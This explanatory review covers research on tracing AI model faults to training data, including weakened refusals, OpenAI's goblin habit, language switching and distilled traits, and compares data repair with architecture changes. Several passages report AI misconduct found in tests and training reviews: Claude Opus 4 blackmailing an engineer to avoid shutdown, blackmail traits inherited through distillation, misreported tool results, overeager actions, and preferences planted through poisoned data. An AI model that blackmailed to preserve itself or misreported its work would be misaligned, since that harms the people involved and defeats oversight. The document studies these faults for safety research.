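All three methods also require someone to notice the fault first. The researchers tried to remove this requirement by comparing random user prompts with random training pairs and grouping those with similar vectors. Some groups reflected harmless changes, such as new formatting and longer greetings. Two others contained harmful requests that the model had started to answer. But in one of these, the matching training pairs rewarded refusal, so the dataset contained contradictory lessons. The researchers don't claim that this method would have found the fault by itself.

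### Predicting faults before training

It may be possible to find such faults before preference training begins. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied Dolci, the data used to fine-tune Olmo 3, by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on it. Their method predicts what a model will learn from the preference data.

1. Run a sparse autoencoder on the accepted and rejected answers, and group features that tend to appear together into concepts.
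2. Group pairs whose answers cover similar concepts, ignoring which answer was accepted.
3. In each group, measure how much more often a concept appears in accepted answers than in rejected ones.
4. Subtract the same figure for the rest of the dataset. Accepted answers may be longer in general, for example, and so contain more of everything.

The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much each concept changed in the model's answers after DPO. A second version, which made predictions for particular kinds of prompt, explained 58%. Many of its groups covered only about 0.1% of the data, which is probably too little to change the model noticeably.

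One prediction was that refusals would weaken, and the model did score lower on a safety test after DPO. Preference datasets from two generations of Olmo therefore had a similar unintended effect. The model also became more willing to go along with users' speculative physics and added more links to answers on sensitive topics.

Bhalla and colleagues then tried to prevent a more visible side effect, the model's growing use of bold text, emoji, tables and dashes. They compared several repairs, including deleting whole pairs, removing only the relevant tokens from training, and changing the reward to

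new reward = old reward − λ × (strength of the unwanted concept)

so that an answer gains nothing just by containing the concept. Removing tokens and changing the reward did most to restore the earlier formatting, and accuracy generally held up. Formatting is spread through many otherwise good answers, so deleting whole pairs is a clumsy way to remove it.

Other faults come from what a dataset leaves out. Claude Haiku 4.5 told a user that 5 + 8 = 13 was incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes errors like this to the way developers assemble fine-tuning data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour. If the examples that teach a model to correct users happen to share a feature of phrasing, the model may start correcting anyone who phrases a question that way.

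The researchers could not check this for Claude because its training data is private. For Tülu 3, an open model, they looked for features that a badly handled prompt shared with the fine-tuning examples. They often found a simple correlation that had persisted through all the later stages of training, and they experimented on the data to test whether such correlations caused the faults. In these cases every example may be correct, as in the hospital data, so adding the missing kind of example could fix the fault better than deleting any.

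### Where OpenAI's goblins came from

*Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI didn't think this was serious at the time, but it investigated further when mentions of the creatures increased with GPT-5.4.

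The first clue came from usage data. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including a playful one called Nerdy. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it.

The second clue came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned them. This is fairly strong evidence, because comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks lead to both goblins and high rewards.

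That didn't explain why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked mentions with and without the personality during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion, which suggests that the habit was spreading from one condition to the other. It likely spread through the reuse of a model's own answers as fine-tuning data. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further investigation found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a filter that deleted every example with an unusual animal would have removed good examples too.

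OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 still had the habit because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed it as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and the company added an instruction against it to the model's Codex prompt.

Mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, but this tested the personality prompt, not the training data. OpenAI never offered Nerdy in GPT-5.5, yet that model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. This fits the theory that training had spread the habit beyond the Nerdy personality, though the two models presumably differ in many other ways. OpenAI did not publish a controlled retraining experiment or any figures for a model trained after the filtering.

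Bhalla and colleagues deliberately planted a goblin habit by rewriting 5% of the answers in a fine-tuning dataset to mention goblins and making matching changes to 5% of the preference data. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to one set of test prompts. Changing the reward or steering the model during preference training greatly reduced such planted habits. The experiment supports the idea that a modest number of examples can spread a habit widely, but it doesn't test whether the Nerdy reward started the unplanted goblin habit.

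OpenAI didn't need influence scores for any of this because the fault involved a distinctive word, which made it easy to count, compare and search for. The weakened refusals in OLMo 2 had no such marker.

### English questions, Russian answers

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The company studied five such conversations with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. In each one, long before Claude switched languages, its activations reflected the language it would switch to. They seemed to reflect a guess about the user's native language.

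The system card does not connect the switching to any training data. Its "Training data review" section covers how the model behaved during training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised several hundred thousand transcripts and rated them for surprising or worrying behaviour. The most common problems were misreported tool results, overeager actions and a tendency to swing between two answers. Such a review could easily miss a faulty fine-tuning example, because it covers what the model wrote, not the answers the model was learning to imitate.

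The explanation came in May 2026 from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues), which used two more copies of the model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

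For one prompt that mentioned vodka, the descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. Claude answered in Russian, and still did when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They suspected that some SFT examples had a prompt translated into English and a reply that someone had forgotten to translate. A model trained on such examples would learn to detect signs of a translated prompt and answer in the original language. The researchers later found such examples in the training data.

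The researchers predicted the kind of faulty data before they found it, which supports the explanation. The descriptions are less reliable, since they often include false details, and the researchers recommend checking them by other means. The paper does not report how many faulty examples there were, or what happened when Claude trained without them. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, states that this data caused the switching, but the published evidence does not establish that.

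Swinging between two answers, which Anthropic calls "answer thrashing", also seems to come from faulty data. In one geometry problem the correct area was 24, but training had rewarded Claude for answering 48. Claude repeatedly worked out 24, wrote 48, and complained about its mistake. An analysis of its activations found a feature promoting "48" that was already active while the model was processing the question. Anthropic often saw this behaviour on problems with wrong reward labels. It is a naturally occurring case of a model memorising wrong labels, which researchers have studied by planting such labels in classifiers' training data. Anthropic did not report correcting the label and retraining the model.

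### Blackmail and stories about evil AI

Anthropic has also blamed a fault on a kind of text without naming particular examples. In up to 96% of runs of a fictional test scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In a post on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company attributed this to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

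In its more cautious technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes: safety training that accidentally rewarded the behaviour, an unwanted lesson from other parts of fine-tuning, and gaps in safety training that let the model fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. They now think the third was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, while the blackmail test gave the model tools and let it act. They think the model's predictions of what an AI would do in such a story most likely came from science fiction.

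Several results support the third explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that it was drawing on general ideas about AI rather than its own safety training. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of new stories about well-behaved AIs made it behave better, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. With a larger set of stories and documents about Claude's principles, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

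But none of these experiments removed the stories about evil AI, and new stories could improve behaviour whatever had caused the problem. A dataset with no fictional AIs also worked. It contained conversations in which Claude advised users facing ethical dilemmas, and training on 3 million tokens of it cut the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests from 22% to about 1%. Training on examples of Claude behaving well in scenarios similar to the tests reduced the rate only to 15%.

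Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the shorter public version, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Anthropic fixed the fault by adding good data, without having to find the bad data. This is useful to developers but leaves the claim about internet text largely untested. Testing it directly would mean pretraining a model without those stories, or at least scoring pretraining documents for their influence on the blackmail. Grosse and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale. They traced a model's reluctance to be shut down to a passage about a computer named Hal, but did not retrain the model without that passage.

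### Ranking the evidence

The table orders the main cases from the strongest to the weakest evidence that the named data caused the fault.

| Case | Proposed cause | Best evidence | Most useful missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened refusals in OLMo 2 | Preference pairs that reward harmful compliance | Retraining after deleting or swapping the pairs, with random deletion for comparison | The same repair on the 32-billion-parameter version |
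| Goblins in OpenAI's models | A reward for playful style, then reuse of the model's answers | Higher rewards for goblins on the same tasks | Training with and without the reward, and with and without the filtered examples |
| Language switching in Claude Opus 4.6 | Translated prompts with untranslated replies | Researchers predicted the faulty data before finding it | Retraining without those examples |
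| Blackmail by Claude 4 models | Internet text about evil AI | Better behaviour after training on stories about good AI | Pretraining without the suspected text |

The order of the middle two is debatable. The untranslated replies are a more specific cause than a reward that spread through several stages of training, and it is easy to understand how they could cause the fault. But OpenAI's case ranks higher because OpenAI measured the reward's preference across many datasets and tracked the habit as it grew, whereas the published evidence for language switching is that some data matched a suspected cause.

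## Why does removing the top-ranked examples sometimes change nothing?

In Olmo 3, deleting the fine-tuning examples ranked most responsible for a behaviour generally worked no better than deleting the same number at random. Rosser and Lee, working with Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, found this for nearly all of the seven behaviours they chose, whichever scoring method they used. The main exception was refusing requests. They had expected a result like the one in OLMo 2, the model's predecessor, where deleting 8% of the preference data undid more than half of a fault. Because the fine-tuning dataset covers so many subjects, they thought deleting the top 5% or 10% of examples would be enough to remove a behaviour.

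### Seven behaviours in Olmo 3

Repeating the full fine-tuning for every test would have taken too much compute, so Rosser and Lee approximated it with smaller runs. They started from the 7-billion-parameter model after midtraining and used LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They trained on 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the SFT data used to train the published model, with the same mix of categories.

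The behaviours included telling users that their feelings are valid, presenting both sides of a question, using bold type and refusing requests. The researchers scored every training example for each behaviour in four ways:

- EK-FAC estimated each example's influence on the target answers. It took about two hours on eight graphics processors.
- For the probe, a larger Olmo model wrote some answers that showed the behaviour strongly and others that avoided it. A logistic regression then found the direction in the activations that best separated the two.
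- The activation method, adapted from Goodfire's, first measured how fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on questions that bring out the behaviour. An example scored highly if fine-tuning had shifted the activations on it in the same direction.
- The LLM judge, a Gemini model, read each example and rated it from −5 to 5. Its prompt told it to ignore the topic and look for habits, such as hedging or deference, that could encourage the behaviour indirectly.

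After deletions of 10% and 25% failed, the researchers used the judge's ranking to delete increasing amounts of data, aiming to make the model present both sides less often. The behaviour became less common, but it declined just as fast when they deleted examples at random. Its frequency depended on how much data the model saw and apparently not on which examples.

The researchers also trained models on a single category of data. A model trained only on coding problems developed many of the same broad behaviours, and so did one trained only on reasoning and science problems. Refusal was an exception, but it returned when the researchers added the 25% of examples that ranked highest for refusal to the coding data. This is good evidence that those examples caused refusal, because both removing them and adding them back changed the behaviour.

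The result for bold type is the hardest to explain, because bold phrases can be found by the asterisks around them, without influence scores. Rosser and Lee stripped the asterisks from the training examples and retrained, but the share of answers containing bold type did not fall.

The experiment could have missed small effects, because a rate near 50% measured on 100 answers has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. The imitation was also weaker than the published model, with 49% of its answers showing the target behaviours to some degree, compared with 98%. But the researchers were looking for large reductions, which a 10-point margin would not hide.

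### The same methods on planted data

Faulty scoring methods could explain this. To check, Rosser and Lee tested the methods on emergent misalignment, using the mixture of risky financial advice and ordinary conversations described earlier. They used each method to select 6,000 of the 12,000 examples for deletion.

| How the researchers chose what to delete | Risky examples left | Misaligned answers (%) |
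|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 6,000 of 12,000 | 18.72 |
| Random | 2,981 of 6,000 | 13.94 |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 of 6,000 | 12.15 |
| Activations | 1,942 of 6,000 | 6.14 |
| Probe | 1,417 of 6,000 | 2.65 |
| LLM judge | 163 of 6,000 | 0.00 |
| Known source of each example | 0 of 6,000 | 0.00 |

All four methods beat random deletion, and the judge did as well as deletion based on knowing where every example came from. The judge's prompt was the same as in the main experiment, apart from the description of the behaviour. A general fault in the methods therefore can't explain the failure on Olmo 3's ordinary fine-tuning data.

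The activation method left more risky examples in the data than EK-FAC did, but the resulting model gave about half as many misaligned answers. The activation method may have removed the more damaging examples. Each rate comes from 800 answers, so sampling error can't explain much of the gap, but randomness in training could also explain part of it.

This was an easier problem, though, because a careful reader could pick out the risky examples one by one. The test doesn't show that the methods would find a cause spread across the dataset.

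### Was the behaviour already there?

Deleting fine-tuning data can't remove something the model learned earlier. These behaviours appeared in 14.5% of the midtrained model's answers and 49% after fine-tuning, but the increase may not mean that fine-tuning taught them. The midtrained model often strayed from the question, so it had fewer opportunities to show behaviours such as validating the user's feelings.

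Rosser and Lee therefore took answers in which the published model showed a behaviour and cut them off just before the behaviour appeared. They had both the midtrained model and the published one continue from the same opening. For most of the behaviours, the two models continued in much the same way. The midtrained model had already learned these behaviours, and starting it partway through a chatbot's answer was enough to produce them.

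A commenter tried to replicate the bold-type experiment with help from Claude. Rosser and Lee had measured bold type at 29% before fine-tuning and 96% after. The commenter measured 69% before fine-tuning, using a chat template (the standard layout that marks who is speaking). If that figure is right, fine-tuning added much less bold type than Rosser and Lee measured. The commenter also found that removing bold type did reduce it in the model's answers when the edits covered the right data and not only the coding examples. So the study's most surprising result may partly reflect which examples the researchers edited. The commenter warned that these replications might be off in subtle ways, because the original code was not public and the questions may have differed.

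Olmo 3 could plausibly have picked up the behaviours early, during midtraining. The 100 billion midtraining tokens include reasoning and instruction-following text, some of it from an older fine-tuning collection that the SFT dataset also draws on. When Rosser and Lee started from a version of the model without midtraining, it could hardly act as an assistant, and only 0.6% of its answers showed any of the behaviours. It needed four times as much fine-tuning to become coherent, and it then showed mostly the same behaviours. Training on a narrow category also reproduced the behaviours less fully than it did with the midtrained model, which suggests that midtraining supplied part of them.

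This explanation doesn't cover everything. In the test with the cut-off answers, refusal and validating feelings did appear to come from fine-tuning, but deletion removed only refusal.

### An assistant character

Rosser and Lee's best guess is that fine-tuning shifts the model into acting as an assistant, and that most of the behaviours follow from that role. In pretraining and midtraining, a model reads a lot of text by and about chatbots. If the easiest way to predict a well-organised answer to a coding problem is to imitate a typical chatbot, then training on code could also produce a model that uses bold type and tells people their feelings are valid, even if no coding example does either.

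That explanation fits the coding experiment well, but Rosser and Lee point out that the coding answers might instead each contain a slight push towards the behaviour, too weak for a judge to notice. Ranking should fail under either explanation. If another model had written the answers to the same coding problems, a general assistant character ought to appear anyway, whereas a slight push should change.

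### Changing the teacher

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports an experiment of this kind. SFT data often consists of another model's answers, so the training is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's outputs. The researchers studied traits that Gemini 3 Flash had after SFT and Olmo 3 did not. Gemini sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a modified version of the scenario in which Claude Opus 4 had done so.

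The researchers trained a pre-SFT version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's data, varying only which model wrote the answers. Both traits persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with Olmo's original answers, which came from two other companies' models. With two other teacher models, the students' scores roughly followed their teachers' scores. The traits therefore came largely from the answers, and neither pretraining nor the choice of prompts had made them inevitable.

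A third trait, Gemini's expression of distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong, behaved differently. It declined when the prompts changed, regardless of where the answers came from. The researchers take this difference as evidence against the simplest version of the character explanation, in which a student learns a single "Gemini" personality with all its traits.

Next the researchers looked for the prompts that mattered for each trait. For date confusion, these were the 734 prompts where one of the answers mentioned a date. For blackmail, they were 540 prompts where one of the answers involved playing a role. The student acquired the trait when Gemini answered only these prompts and Olmo answered the rest, but not when the two models swapped prompts.

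The researchers removed only the prompts that had seemed both sufficient and necessary for the traits, and kept Gemini's answers to all the others, but the traits remained almost unchanged.

Replacing Gemini's answers with another model's teaches the student a different way to respond to a question about dates. If the prompts are removed instead, the student has to generalise from its other training examples, all of which Gemini wrote. The researchers describe milder or related behaviour influencing its responses to the missing prompts. They can't yet tell whether this behaviour comes from a general character or from mild versions of the trait in the remaining answers.

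### Replacing answers where deleting them fails

*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) repeated the blackmail experiment with models that anyone can download. The teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run, and the student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which rarely did. Nemotron was trained on Gemma's answers to 20,000 prompts. An automatic grader marked 844 of the prompts as related to role-play.

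| Training data for Nemotron | Blackmail rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 4.7 |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8 |
| Role-play prompts deleted | 26.2 |
| Role-play prompts answered by Qwen3.5-9B instead | 8.7 |

Luo and colleagues had also found that rewriting examples worked better than deleting them. In Conmy's experiment, the edits covered only 4.2% of the data and left the number of prompts unchanged, so the benefit can't come from training on less data.

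Political censorship is an even clearer case. Qwen3.5-9B, a Chinese model, denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square. Conmy trained a small Llama model on Qwen's answers to the 20,000 general prompts, after deleting the only four examples that a classifier marked as sensitive in China. The Llama model still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with 1% before training.

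A filter could hardly have done better, because the training data contained almost nothing for it to find. Conmy then wrote 660 new prompts about China and added them to the data. The denial rate fell to about 5% when the prompts were paired with honest answers from another model, but rose to 48% when they were paired with Qwen's answers.

Negative emotion also persisted after filtering. Conmy took 20,000 answers from an earlier Gemma model, the teacher, and deleted the 1,011 that showed any trace of it. A student trained on the rest still averaged 0.68 on a ten-point scale of negative emotion. Combining several passes of the judge nearly doubled the number of deletions but lowered the score only to 0.63, a difference within the variation between training runs. Both scores were well above that of a student trained on answers from a Llama model. However, the student's distress was mild and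 much weaker than the teacher's.

Traits don't always pass to the student. In the same experiments, Gemma's blackmail did not transfer to a smaller Qwen model. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained American models on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a heavily censored Chinese model, to improve their financial reasoning. The students became better at finance and no more censored than before. CTGT, the company behind the study, released its own finance models alongside it, so it had an interest in that result. The two results on censorship are compatible. Conmy used general prompts and a model with no chat training of its own, while a model that has already learned how to answer political questions may not change its answers after finance training.

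### A faint signal in every example

These students learned traits from answers that did not visibly show them. In July 2025, Anthropic described an extreme form of this called subliminal learning. A teacher model that liked owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them came to prefer owls too, even though no reader could have filtered the numbers by their meaning.

But subliminal learning happened only when the teacher and student shared a base model. Conmy's students came from different model families than their teachers, and Google DeepMind cites the different starting parameters of its Gemini models as evidence against this explanation. Subliminal learning is also unlikely to explain the Olmo 3 results, since other companies' models wrote the SFT answers.

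Research on subliminal learning helps explain how a signal can be strong in total but faint in each example. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect in two open models to a single direction in the activations. Instructing the teacher model to love owls acts much like adding a fixed vector to its activations, and the student model trained on its outputs gradually learns a similar vector. If every example nudges the student in the same direction, none of them has to contribute much.

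Removing the top-ranked examples can change nothing when many examples contribute about equally to a behaviour. As a hypothetical case, suppose 25,000 examples together push a model towards a behaviour by 25,000 units. If 2,500 of them contribute 10 units each and the rest contribute nothing, deleting those 2,500 removes the whole push. But if every example contributes about 1 unit, in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, the strongest 10% contribute 1.35 units each on average. Even with a perfect ranking, deleting the top 10% would remove only 13.5% of the push, compared with 10% for random deletion. If 15,000 units are enough to produce the behaviour in full, neither deletion would change it.

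The second case looks a lot like the Olmo 3 results, where the two curves also declined together. Better influence scores would not help, because the ranking's accuracy isn't the problem.

*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) similarly reports that an LLM judge can work well when the behaviour is obvious in the documents, but that the task is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset. Its test case uses data from *Phantom Transfer*, an earlier paper in which a student model picked up a teacher's planted preference, for example for Catholicism, even after filtering had removed every example that seemed likely to convey it. The *GhostBusters* method, GradDiff, identified the planted trait without supervision. Identifying the trait doesn't show which examples to delete, but a developer who knows which trait to expect can write answers that counteract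 it.

Researchers disagree about whether a person could find any meaning in such signals. In the comments on the Olmo 3 study, one of the *Phantom Transfer* researchers suggested that the features that call up a character are spread across the text in ways nobody can interpret. One of the Olmo 3 researchers suspected that the effects are subtle but meaningful, and that an expert on Catholicism might find every document slightly favourable to it. Conmy raises a similar doubt about the filters in that work, which may have missed associations such as London with rain. If the signal is readable, a more knowledgeable judge could detect it, but the developer would still need to edit nearly every document in the dataset.

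Training examples that follow every rule can still teach a model to break rules. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) used a teacher model that had learned to favour gambles and sometimes made up justifications for choosing them. Student models learned to rationalise even from dilemmas in which both options were allowed. No answer to these dilemmas could break a rule, so a filter that removes rule-breaking answers would have kept the entire dataset.

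### When no single image matters

The clearest measurements of how individual examples' influence shrinks in large datasets come from image generators. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes how Zheng Dai and David Gifford studied what a generator would have produced without a given training image. To avoid retraining for every image, they built each generator from many smaller components, each trained on a different part of the data. They could then remove an image's influence completely by switching off the components that were trained on it.

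Researchers built 24 image generators, with between 256 and more than 160,000 training images. For each generated picture, they worked out what the generator would have produced without each training item in turn, and measured how far the most different version was from the original. This distance shrank steadily as the dataset grew. With the larger datasets, they could often remove any single image, or all the work of any one artist, without changing the picture. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, reproduces an example from a generator trained on the work of 744 artists, beside the pictures it would have made without each artist.

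To check whether their unusual design caused this pattern, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 separate models on small datasets and saw it again. The pattern also held when they removed a fixed fraction of the data instead of a single item, so each image's shrinking share of the dataset is not the only cause.

Dai argues that if the output stays the same whichever item is removed, it makes little sense to attribute it to any one of them. That is true of single items, but the data as a whole, or a group of images, may still have affected the output. As with the wrongly labelled email that appeared twice, removing one Impressionist's paintings from a generator's training data could cause no visible change because the other Impressionists' paintings are still there.

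Dai and Gifford studied single images rather than a model's general behavior, and they tested removals much narrower than a quarter of a fine-tuning dataset. But they removed the data's effect exactly instead of estimating it, and still often found no change. This rules out one common explanation for a failed deletion, that the influence scores were inaccurate.

### When to expect filtering to work

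Rosser and Lee spent more time and money on retraining than on scoring, so it makes sense to check whether filtering can remove a behaviour before comparing ways to rank the data. The most informative test is to train on a part of the dataset that has no obvious connection with the behaviour. If the behaviour still appears, deleting examples from the other parts is unlikely to remove it. In Olmo 3, training on coding data alone did not produce refusal, but most of the other behaviours appeared even after training on seemingly unrelated data.

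The starting model matters as much as the data. Deleting examples moves a model back towards what it would have been without them, which helps only if that is an improvement. OLMo 2 refused harmful requests before its preference training, so deleting the pairs that weakened its refusals preserved that behaviour. The midtrained Olmo 3 already used bold type and had most of the other habits, so there was no better behaviour to go back to. Having the starting model continue a few half-finished answers shows which situation applies and takes little compute.

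The number of harmful examples a filter has to catch can vary. In the financial-advice test, the judge missed 163 harmful examples and the misalignment still disappeared. But when Google DeepMind put Gemini's answers to just 89 of the 10,000 prompts into otherwise harmless data, the student's blackmail rate rose. A developer therefore can't assume that a filter with 97% recall is good enough, and a list of deletions that works on one dataset may not work on another. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that the same examples can have little effect in one training set and a large effect in another.

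Filtering is therefore most promising when fine-tuning introduced the fault, a limited set of recognisable examples teaches it, and the remaining data doesn't also encourage it. Commenters on the Olmo 3 study noted that its title, which refers to data filtering in general, could mislead people who use the term for pretraining, and one of the researchers agreed that the results don't apply to pretraining. A model can still know about a subject from pretraining when its fine-tuning data leaves that subject out.

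If the teacher model is the source of the problem, replacing some of its answers is a better first experiment than deleting them. The developer can have a different model answer the prompts most closely related to the fault, keep everything else the same, and retrain once. But those prompts may not be obvious. Conmy says it wasn't clear in advance that role-play would be the key to blackmail, and that finding such connections may take human judgement that is hard to automate.

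## Does repairing data help more than changing the architecture?

Repair experiments usually change the data but keep the same architecture (the way the model's layers are built and connected), as Goodfire did with OLMo 2. Such an experiment can show that better data improves a model, but not whether a better architecture would have improved it more.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison trains four models: one with the original data and architecture, one with only the data changed, one with only the architecture changed, and one with both changed. Sebastian Raschka, in an excerpt from *Machine Learning Q and AI*, warns that changing the data and model at the same time makes it hard to tell which change caused the improvement. The model with both changes is still worth training because it shows whether the separate gains add up or overlap.

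The data team and the architecture team also need equal time, skill and computing power. A team that tries 50 architectures and reports the best one has had more chances to get lucky than a team that relabels its data once. All four models need the same test set, with labels that someone has checked. If the test labels are wrong, a good repair can look harmful, as in the example of the foxes labelled as dogs.

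Even a careful comparison can give different answers depending on the starting point. In *CleanML*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) measured how cleaning affects classifiers on 14 datasets. In a dataset of EEG recordings of brain activity, they replaced extreme readings with the average, then trained several types of model on the original and the cleaned data. The table gives the accuracy of three of these models on the same cleaned test set. KNN predicts from the most similar training examples, while AdaBoost and XGBoost combine many simple models.

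| Training data | AdaBoost (%) | KNN (%) | XGBoost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.1 | 82.1 | 86.2 |
| Cleaned | 71.5 | 95.6 | 92.2 |

Whether cleaning the data or changing the model helps more depends on the starting model. A developer who started with AdaBoost would gain 0.4 points by cleaning the data and 15.1 by switching to XGBoost. Starting with KNN, the developer would gain 13.5 points by cleaning the data and only 4.1 by switching to XGBoost. A developer who tried every combination would choose KNN with cleaned data.

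These figures come from a single random split of the data. The test may also slightly favour cleaning, because Li and colleagues cleaned the test set with the same automatic rule as the training data. Models trained on the original readings were therefore tested on data processed differently from their training data.

### Ng's steel inspection project

The best-known case for working on data is much less controlled. In *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng*, Ng (2021) described a project by his company, Landing AI, to detect 39 types of defect in steel sheets for a steel plant. The plant's system was 76% accurate and the target was 90%. Several teams spent months adjusting the model and trying other architectures without any improvement. One of Ng's engineers then worked on the data and raised accuracy to over 90% in about two weeks. 1cademy's *Comparison of Improvements to Code and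 to Data* (2021) reports gains of zero from work on the model and 16.9 percentage points from work on the data.

Ng's example of what the engineer fixed is the labelling of a defect called "foreign particle", which means specks of lubricant on the steel. The defect appeared in about 30 of roughly 10,000 images. Two people had labelled it by drawing boxes around the specks, but in different ways. Neither was wrong, but the inconsistency made the defect harder for the model to learn. The engineer noticed the inconsistency and asked one of them to follow the other's approach.

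This can explain only a small part of the 16.9-point gain. Thirty images are 0.3% of the dataset. If accuracy was an average over the 39 types of defect, going from 0% to 100% on one type would add only 2.6 points. Ng and Landing AI have published little about the other changes, which must account for the rest.

The company's own case study, Landing AI's *LandingLens Deep-Learning Software Cracks Complex Steel Inspection Code*, gives the final accuracy as 93% and raises more doubts about the comparison:

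- The team built a new deep-learning model and spent less than 10% of its time on versions of the model. That is very little, but it means that the data may not have been the only thing that changed.
- An engineer worked with a handful of local staff, and the company's method lets temporary workers do much of the labelling. Two weeks of this can't be compared directly with months of work by programmers.
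- The case study doesn't explain whether the team also relabelled the test images. If the boxes in the test set were inconsistent, no model could have matched all of them, which might help explain why months of model work achieved nothing. Making those boxes consistent would raise measured accuracy even if the detector stayed the same.

Landing AI also sells the labelling software that the team used. The company claims an increase of "more than 20%" in its headline, which is true only in relative terms, since the gain of 16.9 percentage points is about 22% of the 76% baseline.

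The project isn't evidence for training data attribution either, because the engineer found the problem by comparing two people's labels. Influence scores could easily have missed it, because each person's boxes were consistent with one another, as a biased annotator's labels are.

Ng mentioned two other projects in the same talk, one on solar panels and one on surface inspection. He said that data work improved the solar project far more than model work did, but he did not say by how much.

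The talk also gives a theoretical reason why consistent labels matter most in small datasets. If m is the number of training examples, then in some cases

error with inconsistent labels ∝ 1/√m

error with consistent labels ∝ 1/m

With 100 times as many examples, the error falls to a tenth of its original size if the labels are inconsistent, and to a hundredth if they are consistent. A company with 100 million images can average out a lot of noise, as Ng says he did at large internet companies, but a factory with 50 images of a defect can't.

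The faster rate depends on the model being able to learn the correct rule. Ng believes open-source networks are already good enough for many practical tasks. If so, the steel plant's model already benefited from decades of work on architectures, and the failure to improve it further doesn't show that this work mattered less than clean labels.

### Cleaning data or choosing a better model

CleanML is a better test because it compares the best model for the original data with the best model for the cleaned data. For each dataset, Li and colleagues trained seven types of model on each version and picked the best of each by validation score. They repeated this for 20 random splits and counted a difference only if it was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of comparisons, some of which would look significant by chance.

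| What they cleaned | Cleaning helped | No significant difference | Cleaning hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 24 | 9 | 9 |
| Outliers | 31 | 45 | 4 |
| Inconsistent spellings | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Wrong labels in the training data | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Wrong labels in the test data | 11 | 2 | 0 |

The missing-value tests compared cleaning with deleting the incomplete records. The rows for outliers, spellings and duplicates combine tests of cleaning the training data with tests of cleaning the data given to a finished model.

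The two rows on wrong labels are the most relevant to repair. Li and colleagues conclude that correcting labels mostly helps or makes no difference, but nearly all of the benefit came from correcting the test labels, which directly changes the measured accuracy. When they corrected the training labels with cleanlab, the best model got worse slightly more often than it got better.

Most of those wrong labels were planted, at a rate of 5% in one or more classes. Only one dataset, about clothing, had real labeling errors. On that dataset, automatic correction made the results worse in 9 of 14 comparisons across the seven models, but correction by people worked better than the best automatic method. So poor results from automatic repair don't show that the data was fine or that a different architecture was needed.

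Li and colleagues also compared cleaning with models that tolerate errors, including NaCL, a form of logistic regression for data with missing values. Ordinary logistic regression on cleaned data beat NaCL on two of six datasets, tied on three and lost on one. When any of seven types of model could be used with the cleaned data, cleaning won on five of the six. Li and colleagues see this as an argument for cleaning, because any model can use cleaned data, while a robust model usually handles only one kind of error. That is an advantage, but the three additional wins came from changing the model.

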